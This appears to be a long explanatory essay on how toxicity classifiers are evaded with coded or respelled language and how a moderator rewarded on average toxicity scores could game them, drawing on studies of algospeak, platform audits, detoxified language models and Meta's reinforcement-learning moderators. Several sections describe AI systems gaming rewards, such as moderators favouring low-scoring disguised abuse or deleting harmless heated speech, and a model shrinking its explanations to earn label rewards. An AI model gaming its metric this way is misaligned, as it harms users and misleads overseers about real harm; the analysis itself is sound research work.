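To measure both curves, they wrote 20 short sentences of misinformation about COVID-19. They used GPT-4o to identify the most important words, then altered one to five of them by hand, using seven kinds of algospeak. Seven language models classified each of the 700 altered sentences by whether it contained misinformation. In a separate test, the same models tried to restore the original words, and their success served as a proxy for human understanding.

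The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, as the number of altered words at which each ability fell to half.

| Alteration | Detection | Understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrases | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling that produces another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Spelling by sound | 5.2 | Not within five words |
| Respelling that produces a non-word | Not within five words | Not within five words |

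The fractions come from fitting a curve through whole numbers of words. With code words, the model lost the meaning long before it stopped detecting misinformation. A single code word reduced correct answers to about 40%. When respelling produced non-words, the model could still read most of them, but it also flagged more than 80% of the sentences that contained five such words. Of the other alterations, only respelling into real words and spelling by sound seem to leave a little room for messages that readers understand and the classifier misses. In both cases, the curves for understanding fit the data too poorly to support a strong conclusion.

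For code words, the other six models showed the same pattern. Understanding fell to half at between 0.5 and 1.2 altered words, and detection at between 1.7 and 2.7. (The paper's appendix gives 3.7 for GPT-4o-mini's detection instead of 2.7, which would make the gap wider.) The figures for respelling are less reliable. GPT-4o's understanding is estimated to fall to half at −0.95 altered words, which is impossible. The appendix also lists identical figures for Mistral and Qwen in five of the seven rows for understanding, which may be a mistake.

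### Whether people read like language models

Human readers might do better than these models. The test counted a word as understood only if the model's answer was at least 95% similar to the original. If a writer replaces "mask" with "face covering", readers will still understand, but a model that doesn't answer "mask" fails. This probably explains why paraphrasing, which is supposed to preserve the meaning, did worst.

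People could also do worse than the models in some cases. The models had to restore altered words, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may not notice that a familiar word has a second meaning. There is some direct evidence of how people handle misspellings. In the 2019 study that used a substitute classifier to attack Perspective, readers called the altered insults toxic almost as often as the originals.

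The choice of COVID-19 misinformation also affects how far the results apply to abuse. A false claim about masks and oxygen contains several important words, so a classifier can still recognise it after the writer has replaced one or two. Many insults depend mostly on a single word, and replacing it with a code word could be enough to escape detection. But insults are also easier to guess, because readers can tell that "you complete doorknob" is an insult even if they have never seen "doorknob" used that way. A language model could also infer this from the phrasing, though a classifier that relies on individual words might not. Code words probably lose more readers than misspellings do in abuse too, but there is no reason to expect the same numbers.

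These results differ from those of EvoHarmBench, where most of the rewritten posts passed and stayed recognisable, but the methods also differed. Fillies and colleagues altered sentences in fixed ways and reported how well each kind of alteration worked on average, while the EvoHarmBench program kept adjusting its strategy until it found something that worked. A method that usually fails can still be useful to someone who only needs one wording that passes. EvoHarmBench also started with posts that had already evaded moderation, and its test of understanding was easier because it asked whether the harm was still recognisable, with the original available for comparison.

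### How shared knowledge moves the limit

The value of β depends on the reader. Fillies and colleagues use the psychologist Herbert Clark's term "common ground" for what people in a conversation already know and assume about each other. The more common ground they share, the more altered words they can understand, and the further the curve moves to the right.

Suppose that α is 2, and that β is 5 for the members of a forum and 2 for strangers. Then 88% of the members understand a message with four code words, but only 2% of the strangers do. The message is well within the limit on the forum. If 100 members and 900 strangers see it on a larger platform, only about 104 of the 1,000 readers understand it.

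A group can use more heavily coded wording if it teaches people the code, but this takes time. A program can produce a new code word in seconds, but every reader still has to learn it. Fillies and colleagues suggest that pushing abusers towards structured codes would help moderators, because such codes take effort to develop and explain.

This argument depends on the writer wanting as many readers as possible, as someone spreading misinformation usually does. A bully may need to reach only the target, and the two may share years of history that no classifier or moderator has access to. An old nickname from school can then be enough to hurt, so the bully doesn't need to search for wording that passes.

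## How a moderator rewarded on the scores games them too

A learned moderator can find ways to lower toxicity scores, just as users do. If a platform trains it to maximize R, the negative of the average toxicity score of the visible messages, it tries actions and repeats those that raise R. A given drop in the average score raises R by the same amount whether the action protected someone or only changed the scores.

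No platform is publicly known to have trained a deployed moderator with average toxicity as its reward, but companies publish little about their rewards, so one could exist. The evidence on what such a moderator would do comes from proofs, simulations, language models trained to write low-scoring text, and moderators trained on other rewards.

### Four ways to lower the average

| What the moderator does | Evidence so far |
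| --- | --- |
| Shows the lower-scoring version of a harmful post | A proof that it works, and simulations with invented scores |
| Leaves disguised abuse up | Argued from the formula for R |
| Removes heated but harmless talk | Argued from known classifier errors, though Meta observed a similar problem in a system that fights data scraping |
| Drives out groups whose dialect scores high | Argued for moderators, though researchers observed a related effect in language models |

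A moderator rewarded for low average toxicity can benefit from disguised abuse by leaving it up. A coded insult that scores 0.05 lowers the average on most pages, so deleting it would reduce the moderator's reward. If the platform weights each score by the number of people who see the message, the moderator could gain more by showing the insult to more people. There is no known experiment in which a moderator learned to keep or promote disguised insults.

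Heated but harmless talk, by contrast, can score too high. In the RECAST study, an affectionate sentence with a swear word scored far above a death wish, so a moderator trained on R would delete the affectionate sentence first. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) points out that Perspective's raters, who did not see the conversation, could also misread what a writer meant. The moderator learns these misreadings through R, which doesn't reward it for correcting them.

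Dialect can affect the average toxicity score even if the moderator can't recognise dialects. Suppose that speakers of one dialect write half the messages on a forum and average 0.20, while everyone else averages 0.12. Readers find the two groups equally harmful. The overall average is 0.16. If the dialect speakers leave, it falls to 0.12, even though the remaining members are no kinder. A moderator could cause this by deleting high-scoring messages. More of those would come from the dialect speakers, who might eventually give up and leave.

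### Switching between versions of the same post

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses what happens when a platform whose recommendations are being audited can choose between variants of the same harmful content. Regulators are moving towards audits of this kind under the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. A platform can often show the same content with a different caption, thumbnail, translation or automatic summary. When several users have posted nearly the same thing, it can also choose whose post to recommend.

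Burnat and Davidson put variants with the same meaning into a semantic class. One of their examples, from HateCheck, contains "I hate women", "I detest women" and two similar sentences. The auditor publishes in advance the rules for which changes count (such as respelling or paraphrase), what must stay the same (such as the target) and how confident the auditor must be that two versions match. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one class.

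The platform's choices then come down to two sums over all variants v:

M = Σ x(v) × m(v)

H = Σ x(v) × h(v)

Here x(v) is the share of views that go to variant v, m(v) is its score, and h(v) is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. M is the average score per view, and H is the share of views that go to harmful variants. If every message gets the same number of views, M is R without the minus sign.

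M can be gamed whenever two variants in the same harmful class have different scores. For example, if two variants score 0.95 and 0.15, M is 0.95 when the platform shows only the first and 0.15 when it shows only the second, but H is 1 both times. Classifiers often give an insult and its respelling different scores, so an average of message scores is nearly always open to this kind of gaming.

Burnat and Davidson repair the metric by giving every variant the highest score in its class, which they call the semantic envelope. Switching to a milder-looking variant then leaves M unchanged, and the platform can lower M only by showing less from high-scoring classes.

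Giving every variant the class average would also remove the benefit of switching, but it would lower the score of the most obviously harmful version. Burnat and Davidson wanted a repair that never lowers the classifier's score for any variant. If such a repair also gives every variant in the class the same score, that score must be at least as high as the highest one the classifier gave. The class maximum is therefore the lowest score that meets both conditions.

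### What a budget of 0.20 guarantees

Burnat and Davidson tested the repair on a made-up catalogue of four harmless items, which score between 0.05 and 0.14, and three harmful ones. Each harmful item comes in two versions.

| Harmful item | Original version | Disguised version | Both versions after the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
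| Third | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Suppose the auditor accepts any platform whose M is at most 0.20, a limit that the paper calls the budget. After the repair, every harmful view has a score of at least 0.85, so M is at least 0.85 × H. This gives a ceiling on harm:

H ≤ 0.20 / 0.85 ≈ 0.235

A platform that passes the audit can therefore have at most 23.5% of its views on harmful items. Without the repair, the lowest harmful score is 0.10, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0, or 200%, which doesn't limit harmful views.

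The ceiling holds whatever the platform does. To see what the platform would choose, Burnat and Davidson made the harmful items more engaging than the harmless ones, then calculated the mix of items that earns the most engagement within the budget.

| Score used in the audit | Harmful share of views | Engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each variant's own score | 100% | 0.820 |
| Class average | 14.6% | 0.683 |
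| Class maximum | 7.4% | 0.672 |

With the variants' own scores, the platform shows only the disguised version of the first harmful item and passes the audit with an M of 0.15. With the class maximum, it mostly shows the most engaging harmless item and adds as much of the first harmful item as the budget allows. The harmful share stays well below 23.5% because the harmless item, which scores 0.14, uses about two-thirds of the budget.

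The gap was similar in 500 randomly generated catalogues, where the harmful share of views averaged 100% without the repair and 11.6% with it. In a test on real HateCheck sentences, the repair lowered the harmful share from 47.2% to 17.2%. But the scores and engagement figures were still invented, and every test included low-scoring versions of harmful items. The tests show how large the gap can be, but nobody has measured it on a real platform.

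Unlike this platform, a moderator trained on R alone would show only the harmless item that scores 0.05 from the same catalogue, because R does not reward engagement. It would game the score by switching versions only if it had some reason to keep the harmful post, such as a reward that includes engagement or a rule that lets it rewrite captions and summaries but not remove posts.

### What the repair assumes

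The ceiling of 0.235 depends on every class being entirely harmful or entirely harmless. This condition is hard to meet for coded words such as "goyslop", because their meaning depends on the writer and the auditor sees only the text. If a harmless sentence is in a hateful class, the repair gives it that class's highest score too, which creates a false positive. Long chains of matches make this more likely, because each step can change the meaning slightly.

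A stricter matching rule reduces such mistakes but can weaken the guarantee. In one test, Burnat and Davidson raised the required confidence from 0.70 to 0.90, which separated the two versions of one harmful item. The disguised version was then in a separate class with a highest score of 0.10, and the ceiling for a budget of 0.20 rose back to 2.0.

The classifier also has to give a high score to at least one version of each harmful message. If the highest score in a harmful class is 0.05, the ceiling is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, which is even less useful. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such classes separately as uncertified. Politely worded encouragement to starve could be one such class, since every version may score low.

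When the auditor's labels may be wrong, the ceiling rises by the maximum error rate. For a lowest class maximum of 0.90 and an error rate of up to 18% for each variant, the ceiling is 0.20 / 0.90 + 0.18, or about 0.40. The 18% limit must hold for every variant, not just on average, because the platform could show only the variants that the auditor got wrong. Someone therefore has to check each one. Burnat and Davidson estimate that three judgments on each of 20 variants take about an hour of work, but they have not tried this with annotators.

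Finally, the repair requires a complete list of variants and fixed rules. It stops a platform from exploiting known disguises, but the paper explicitly leaves out evasion by users, who can keep inventing new ones. When a forum invents a new code for an insult, no published class contains it, so the code keeps its low score until the auditor adds it.

### Language models pushed towards low scores

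In 2021, years before these audits, a DeepMind team used Perspective scores to make a language model less toxic, then asked people whether it had worked. The team tested three methods, alone and together, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues). They removed high-scoring web pages from the training text, used a second classifier to reject high-scoring outputs, and used another to steer the model while it wrote. The strictest training filter removed every page that scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the pages.

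The model then continued each of a large set of prompts 25 times. The original model produced at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 for 87% of toxic prompts and 44% of other prompts. The strongest combinations of methods reduced these figures to 8% and 1%.

Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per method, and methods with lower Perspective scores generally got lower toxicity ratings from people too. Lowering a toxicity score can therefore reduce toxicity, at least when nobody is disguising toxic language.

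After the strongest interventions, high toxicity scores were much less reliable than before. Raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be false positives. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

This can happen even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a model produces 100 high-scoring texts, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are harmless. If an intervention removes 76 toxic texts and 5 harmless ones, 19 remain, and 15 of those are harmless. Lowering the score further would then mostly remove harmless text. A moderator trained on R could likewise make useful deletions at first and increasingly pointless ones later.

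Welbl and colleagues also compared prompts from tweets in African American English with prompts from tweets in what the dataset calls White-aligned English. The Perspective rows below show how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5. The human rows show average toxicity ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure and model | African American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- |
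| Perspective, original model | 72% | 59% |
| Perspective, strictest training filter | 22% | 14% |
| Human raters, original model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters, strictest training filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective rated the continuations of African American English prompts as toxic more often, but people saw little difference. The human comparison used only 100 samples per cell, so it could have missed a small gap. Filtering also made the model worse at predicting tweets in African American English, more so than for other tweets. The original model was already worse at this dialect, which made up 0.07% of its training pages.

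The filter therefore lowered scores partly by removing text about and by particular groups. This is the best evidence that excluding a dialect can lower scores, but it comes from a language model, which can't drive anyone off a forum. Whether a moderator would drive people off also depends on how they react when it deletes their messages.

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) used a toxicity classifier as the reward for training GPT-2, an early language model. They warned that an ordinary classifier would steer the model away from mentioning minorities, because it often flags harmless text about them. They trained their own classifier to reduce this bias and reported better results than earlier methods on automatic measures. Welbl and colleagues had warned that it was unclear whether improving such measures further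 would make the text less toxic to human readers.

The reward can also change when the moderator does nothing. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* used a newer version of Perspective to rescore the prompts from Welbl and colleagues. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only about 200 changed the other way. A similar update on a live platform would have raised R immediately.

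### What Meta has rewarded instead

Facebook has used reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its hate speech classifiers since 2020. Meta AI's *Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020) describes the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer, which selects the training examples that should produce the best classifier. Its reward is based on how well people on the live platform were measured to be protected from seeing hate speech. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI that knows hate*, Facebook's technology chief Mike Schroepfer summed up its instructions as "find this thing we want to remove".

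This goal resembles prevalence, the share of viewed content that is hate speech. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, calls it the most important measure and puts it at about 5 views in every 10,000. A harmless argument full of swear words would raise an average toxicity score but not prevalence. But measured prevalence will still be too low if whoever measures it doesn't recognise disguised hate speech.

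Another Meta system, described in *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025), is closer to a learned moderator because it chooses whether to block a request, demand a CAPTCHA or do nothing. Meta deployed it on Instagram and Facebook to reduce scraping, the automated copying of users' data, so it doesn't judge speech. For each action, it predicts how much abuse would follow and how much the action would harm ordinary users. Compared with hand-written rules, it reduced scraping by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no measured harm to users.

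Wilson and colleagues include the cost to users because a platform could otherwise end all abuse by blocking everyone. In practice, they saw signs that their system was acting against too many people on the mobile website. After they added another measure of user experience to the system's goals, the number of users leaving fell by 68%. R doesn't include any cost to users, so it wouldn't discourage a moderator trained on it from removing too much.

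### Explanations that shrank to almost nothing

Meta has also trained language models to apply its content rules. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a policy, a piece of content and some details about the account. The model had to reason through the policy step by step, then decide whether the content broke it. For each case, the training method generates several answers and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

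At first, the reward depended on whether the final label matched the correct one. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 during training, and some answers contained little more than "true" or "false". Accuracy also soon stopped improving.

Meta wanted sound reasoning as well as correct labels but rewarded only the labels, so the model learned to earn the reward without sound reasoning. This is different from gaming a toxicity score by lowering it. Training didn't reward the model for making content look harmless, because it would have lost the reward for calling a harmful post harmless.

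The short explanations also distorted a second measure. Liu and colleagues used other models to check the explanations for factual errors, and the error rate seemed to fall. Suppose each long explanation makes ten claims, two of them wrong, and each short one makes a single claim with the same 20% chance of being wrong. Switching to short explanations lowers the share containing an error from 100% to 20%, although each claim is as unreliable as before. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model was increasingly writing justifications to fit the label, not getting better at basing its reasoning on the facts.

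They then used a reward with four equally weighted parts:

R_total = ¼ × (accuracy + format + length + rubric)

The length part rewards explanations whose length falls within a target range. For the rubric part, another language model or a human annotator checks the reasoning against specific questions, such as whether it correctly compared two profile pictures. The table gives F1 scores on one of Meta's tasks for two versions of Qwen, an open language model.

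| Reward | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| With length added | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With length and rubric added | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Adding the rubric improved both models, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Even with the rubric, 46% of the content each model flagged did not break the rules. The models' labels improved, but this doesn't directly show that their explanations became more truthful. The rubric score kept rising after the accuracy reward levelled off, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model was learning more about the task. It could also have been learning what the judge scores highly, since the judge's score is another proxy.

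Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed few expert labels. Training on 61 examples, chosen because the model's own answers to them disagreed, gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. Platforms may be tempted to use toxicity scores instead because expert labels are expensive. The paper reports that trained reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week after months of preparation, whereas a classifier can score every message at once.

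*BLM-Guard* (2026), a moderator for advertisements, has a similar combined reward. The reward depends on whether the moderator matches the platform's rules and uses the right format, and on another model's critique of its reasoning. As in Meta's study, the moderator gets no reward for a low toxicity score.

### A reward for finding toxicity

A game chat moderator can be rewarded for finding abuse. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) studies voice chat in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. Listening to every player is expensive, so the paper's algorithm decides before each match whose voice chat to monitor. Its reward falls by c for each player it monitors and rises by 1 when it finds toxic speech.

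| Decision | Player is toxic | Player is not toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | 1 − c | −c |
| Don't monitor | 0 | 0 |

If a player has a probability p of being toxic, the expected reward for monitoring them is p − c, so monitoring is worthwhile when p is greater than c. The algorithm estimates p from eight facts, such as the player's skill, recent reports against them and whether they are playing with friends. To learn more, it also monitors some players whose p is uncertain. It updates its estimates once a day.

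The data covered 207 million cases, each consisting of one player in one match, and about one in 2,700 was toxic. When the algorithm could monitor 30% of cases, it found 72% of the toxic ones. A simpler method, which monitored players at random and kept following anyone it caught, found 48%. Morrier and colleagues tested both methods on recorded data, not live matches.

The algorithm can learn to ignore disguised abuse, even though it earns no reward for making chat look cleaner. "Toxic" in the reward table means that ToxMod, a commercial tool that analyses speech and tone, flagged the player. If a player uses a code that ToxMod doesn't recognize, each attempt to monitor them earns −c, and the algorithm learns not to monitor similar players. False positives have the opposite effect. Players with friends on their team were flagged more often, and if some of this was friendly banter, the algorithm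 would learn to monitor friends more closely.

### A simulation without disguises

In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) simulated a platform with 10,000 users over 100 time steps. For each post, a moderator chooses between no action, a warning, lower visibility, removal and a ban. These actions also affect users' later behaviour. For example, a removal makes a user 20% less active on average.

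The moderators had to reduce harmfulness to a target while keeping activity and engagement at their normal levels. The table shows the loss for each goal, which is the squared relative distance from the target. For example, an activity loss of 0.34 means 58% less activity than intended.

| Moderator | Harmfulness | Activity | Engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No moderation | 0.462 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
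| Removes every post above 0.7 | 0.000 | 0.340 | 0.305 |
| Matches the action to the post's severity | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.161 |
| Predicts the effects of each action | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Also responds to past and current errors | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.029 |

The moderator that removed posts scoring above 0.7 met the harmfulness target by losing much of the platform's activity. It would have looked perfect if harmfulness had been the only goal. The predictive moderator banned many users early on when it considered only the current or next time step. When it looked 50 steps ahead, it stopped using bans, because banned users never post again.

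The simulated users can't disguise their messages. The program draws each post's harmfulness from a distribution for that user, and the moderator reads the exact number. A lower score always means less harm, so the simulation has no coded insults, misread dialects or false positives. It can show a moderator sacrificing participation to meet a target, but not one exploiting the difference between score and harm.

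This limitation also affects how well warnings seem to work. In the simulation, a warning makes a user's later posts 10% less harmful on average, a figure based on research from real platforms. If some warned users on a real platform disguised their insults instead, the moderator would overestimate the benefit of warnings and use them more often.

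## What the reward measures once both sides adapt

When a platform would block someone's comment, that person can give up, write something milder or disguise what they wanted to say. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this kind of choice as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant can alter their input before the classifier judges it. Contestant's payoff is

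payoff = f(y) − c(x, y)

Here x is the original input, y is the altered one, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. The value f(y) is 1 if the classifier accepts y and −1 if it rejects it. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes the lowest-cost change that gets the input accepted, as long as that cost is less than 2.

Suppose we rate how much an angry commenter dislikes each alternative to a plain insult. Respelling the insult rates 0.3, and using a code word rates 1.2 because some readers won't understand it. A polite version rates 2.5 because it no longer insults anyone. The commenter will respell the insult. If the platform learns to catch respellings, they will switch to the code word, and if it catches that too, they will give up. But if the polite version rated only 1.0, they would turn polite as soon as respelling stopped working. The same improvement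 in the classifier can therefore make the commenter polite or make them disguise the insult better, depending on which they dislike less.

If Jury knows the costs, it can plan for these changes. Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success at school until parents start buying books they never read. Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in, so the school can raise the requirement to 199. A family with 100 books can still reach it by buying 99 more, but a family with 99 would need 100 more, at a cost of 2. The drawback is that families who already deserved a place now have to buy up to 99 books too.

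A comment site could lower its threshold to catch disguised insults. But if a disguise lowers an insult's score from 0.9 to 0.2, the threshold has to be below 0.2, and the site will also block heated but harmless comments that score 0.4. The people who write those comments have no reason to expect to be blocked, so they won't have changed their wording.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates of how much spammers lose by changing their messages were somewhat wrong. Spam suits the method because some changes, such as removing the link to a malicious website, defeat the purpose of the message. By contrast, someone who respells an insult loses very little.

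### Posting right up to the limit

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, adapt this game to social media. Their users want attention, which they get by joining a harmful trend, but they also dislike moving too far from what they meant to say. A user who meant to post x and posts z instead gets

u(z) = gain(z) − c × (distance between x and z)²

The gain grows as z gets closer to the trend, but it is 0 if the filter blocks the post. The number c is how much the user minds changing the message.

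In the paper, x and z are lists of numbers that describe a message. A single number also works, with higher values closer to the trend. Suppose the gain equals z, c is 0.25 and the filter blocks everything above 8. Without the filter, every user would move up by 2, because they would lose more than they gained by moving further.

| User meant to post | Would post without a filter | Posts with the filter | Reason |
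| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | The filter allows the version they like best |
| 7 | 9 | 8 | The filter blocks that version, so they post the closest one it allows |
| 9 | 11 | 8 | Retreating costs 0.25 and gains 8 |
| 15 | 17 | 15, which the filter blocks | Retreating would cost 12.25 and gain only 8 |

Ahmadi and colleagues call the squared distance between what people mean and what they post "social distortion". For the user who meant to post 7, the filter reduces this distortion from 4 to 1. They recommend setting the threshold close to many messages, because a filter most influences the users who write them, and capping how many posts the filter may block. Finding the best such filter is computationally intractable in general, even for simple linear filters, so they use an approximation, which they have tested only on synthetic data.

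The third user in the table, who moves from 9 to 8, doesn't count towards distortion. Ahmadi and colleagues consider this kind of change beneficial because it brings the message in line with the platform's rules. That makes sense if a message at 8 really is milder than one at 9. With toxicity scores, however, the user can also get below the limit by disguising the message, which lowers its score without making it milder.

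### How a classifier changes its own data

The game so far has one round, but platforms retrain their classifiers on new messages, which people wrote with the old classifier in mind. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop. A prediction is called performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

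They write D(θ) for the data that appear when a platform uses the model θ. Retraining then means

θ_next = the model with the smallest average error on D(θ_now)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. A stable classifier makes as few errors as possible on the messages people write in response to it, but a different classifier might make fewer errors by leading people to write messages that are easier to judge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data change only a little when the model does. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the best one.

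When the data change more sharply in response to the model, retraining may never converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so with repeated retraining its prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen with a code word. The classifier flags it and abusers stop using it, so the next batch of data contains only harmless uses. The retrained classifier then stops flagging the word, and abusers start using it again.

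The game between Jury and Contestant is a special case of performative prediction. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference is that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data change, not about what each person wants. One person's switch from an insult to a code word is sudden, but across thousands of users, some of whom find switching harder than others, the change may be gradual enough for the theory to apply.

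Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more optimistic result for models that strongly influence their own data. Hardt's example is a video site that promotes the videos it expects people to watch, which makes people watch them more. If watch time also depends a little on the quality of the video, that quality is a "stable signal", because it doesn't depend on the model. In the simplest case, each round of retraining gives

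next prediction = (α × signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

where α is the strength of the signal, β is the strength of the model's own influence, and δ is a penalty that shrinks all predictions. Suppose that α × signal is 0.2, β is 1.5 and the first prediction is 1. Without a penalty, the predictions grow to 1.7, 2.75 and beyond. With δ = 1 they fall to 0.85 and 0.74 and eventually settle at 0.4. If the signal were half as strong, they would settle at 0.2, so the final predictions are proportional to the signal even though the model's influence is much stronger.

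For abuse, the stable signal might be how much a message hurts its target, but the new labels have to contain that signal. If a platform labels new messages with the old classifier's scores, α is 0 and β is 1. The predictions then stay the same unless there is a penalty, which shrinks them towards 0.

Disguise can also violate the theorem's assumption about which messages people write. The model may change how often each kind of message appears, but it can't lead people to write kinds that had no chance of appearing before, as they do when they invent a code. Hardt also covers signals that change over time. With a large enough penalty, the effect of the model's starting point still fades, but the model may never settle if the meanings of words keep changing.

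A platform that doesn't retrain has a different problem. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (Khan and Wright, 2022) models a regulator that fines a platform for falling below a required standard. The model assumes that people who spread disinformation gradually learn to get round any fixed rule, so the platform needs less and less effort to comply. A larger fine doesn't help, because a platform that already complies has no fine to avoid. Tightening the rules after harmful events can help, but only if the regulator overreacts and demands more effort than would be ideal. These conclusions depend on the assumption that fixed rules lose their force, which the paper doesn't test.

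None of this work studies a moderator trained on R. Retraining at least aims for accurate scores, which R doesn't reward.

### A page with 1,000 messages

Suppose a page has 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful and score 0.9 each, 50 are heated but harmless and score 0.4 each, and 850 are calm and score 0.03 each. The average score is 0.136. The moderator has time to remove either 30 of the harmful messages or all 50 heated ones.

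Then users adapt. Of the 100 people who wrote harmful messages, 30 stop posting. The moderator removes the messages of another 10, and the remaining 60 disguise theirs well enough to score 0.2. The heated and calm messages stay the same. The table shows the average score before and after these changes, and how each action would affect it. A lower average means a higher reward.

| Action | Average before users adapt | Average after |
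| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.136 | 0.060 |
| Remove 30 harmful messages | 0.112 | 0.055 |
| Remove 50 heated messages | 0.122 | 0.041 |

The average has fallen by 56%, while the number of visible harmful messages has fallen by only 40%, from 100 to 60. A platform that watched the average would overestimate its success.

The change in incentives is worse. At first, the moderator earns more by removing harmful messages, which is the right action. After users change their text, the same reward and classifier let it earn more by removing heated messages, which does nothing about the harm.

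To see why, suppose the moderator removes k messages that all score s from a page with N messages. The average falls by

k × (s − average) / (N − k)

Removing a message earns more reward if its toxicity score, s, is far above the average. When users disguise harmful messages, s drops from 0.9 to 0.2, and removing those messages goes from earning the most reward to earning less than removing heated ones.

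### When the right action still pays

The numbers in the example are invented, and other numbers can give a different result. Each row below changes one part of the example after users have adapted.

| Change to the example | Average after removing 30 harmful messages | Average after removing heated messages | Which removal earns more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.055 | 0.041 | Heated |
| The moderator can remove only 30 heated messages | 0.055 | 0.049 | Heated |
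| The moderator can remove only 10 heated messages | 0.055 | 0.056 | Harmful |
| 20 of the 60 remaining authors don't disguise their messages | 0.055 | 0.057 | Harmful |
| Disguised messages score 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.074 | Harmful |
| Heated messages score 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.041 | Harmful |

Disguise reverses the order only if it is both common and effective. If at least 19 of the 60 authors left their messages undisguised, the moderator would still earn more by removing harmful messages, because it could start with the undisguised ones. Removing harmful messages would also earn more if disguised messages scored above about 0.62, or if the classifier scored the heated messages below about 0.14. A platform with a good classifier and few determined abusers might therefore never have this problem.

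The order also matters only if the moderator can remove a limited number of messages. A moderator with no limit would delete both the heated messages and the disguised ones, because both score above the average, and leave only the calm ones. That would remove all the harm in this example, along with all 50 harmless arguments. It would miss only messages disguised well enough to score no higher than the calm ones.

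Burnat and Davidson's repair gives every version of a message the highest score in its class. This would return the disguised messages to 0.9 and restore the original order, but only for disguises on the auditor's list.

### Five reasons why an average falls

The average toxicity score on a real platform can fall because people have become kinder, but it can also fall for other reasons. The next table starts again with the original page of 1,000 messages and makes one change at a time.

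| Change | Average | Visible harmful messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.136 | 100 |
| Real change: 30 harmful authors write calm messages instead | 0.109 | 70 |
| Disguise: 30 harmful authors disguise their messages | 0.115 | 100 |
| Departure: 30 harmful authors leave the site | 0.112 | 70 |
| Lost harmless speech: 30 people stop posting heated messages | 0.127 | 100 |
| Changed classifier: every score falls by 34% | 0.089 | 100 |

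In the main example, disguise accounts for 56% to 58% of the fall in the average, depending on whether one counts it before or after the other changes. The 30 people who stopped posting account for most of the rest. Some may have decided to stop insulting people, and others may have moved to another site to do it.

A platform can detect some of these causes with numbers it already has. If people leave or stop arguing, the number of active users or messages falls. If the classifier has changed, old messages get different scores when they are scored again. But it is hard to tell whether users have become less toxic or are disguising their toxicity, because both keep the number of messages the same and lower the scores by similar amounts. To tell the difference, someone who knows the codes has to read the messages.

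### The same text with a new score

The 34% in the last row of the table comes from the rescored prompts in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Between 2020 and February 2023, the average score of these roughly 99,000 texts fell from 0.29 to 0.19, or by 34%, and the paper reports 49% fewer texts labelled toxic. (The counts in its own table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.)

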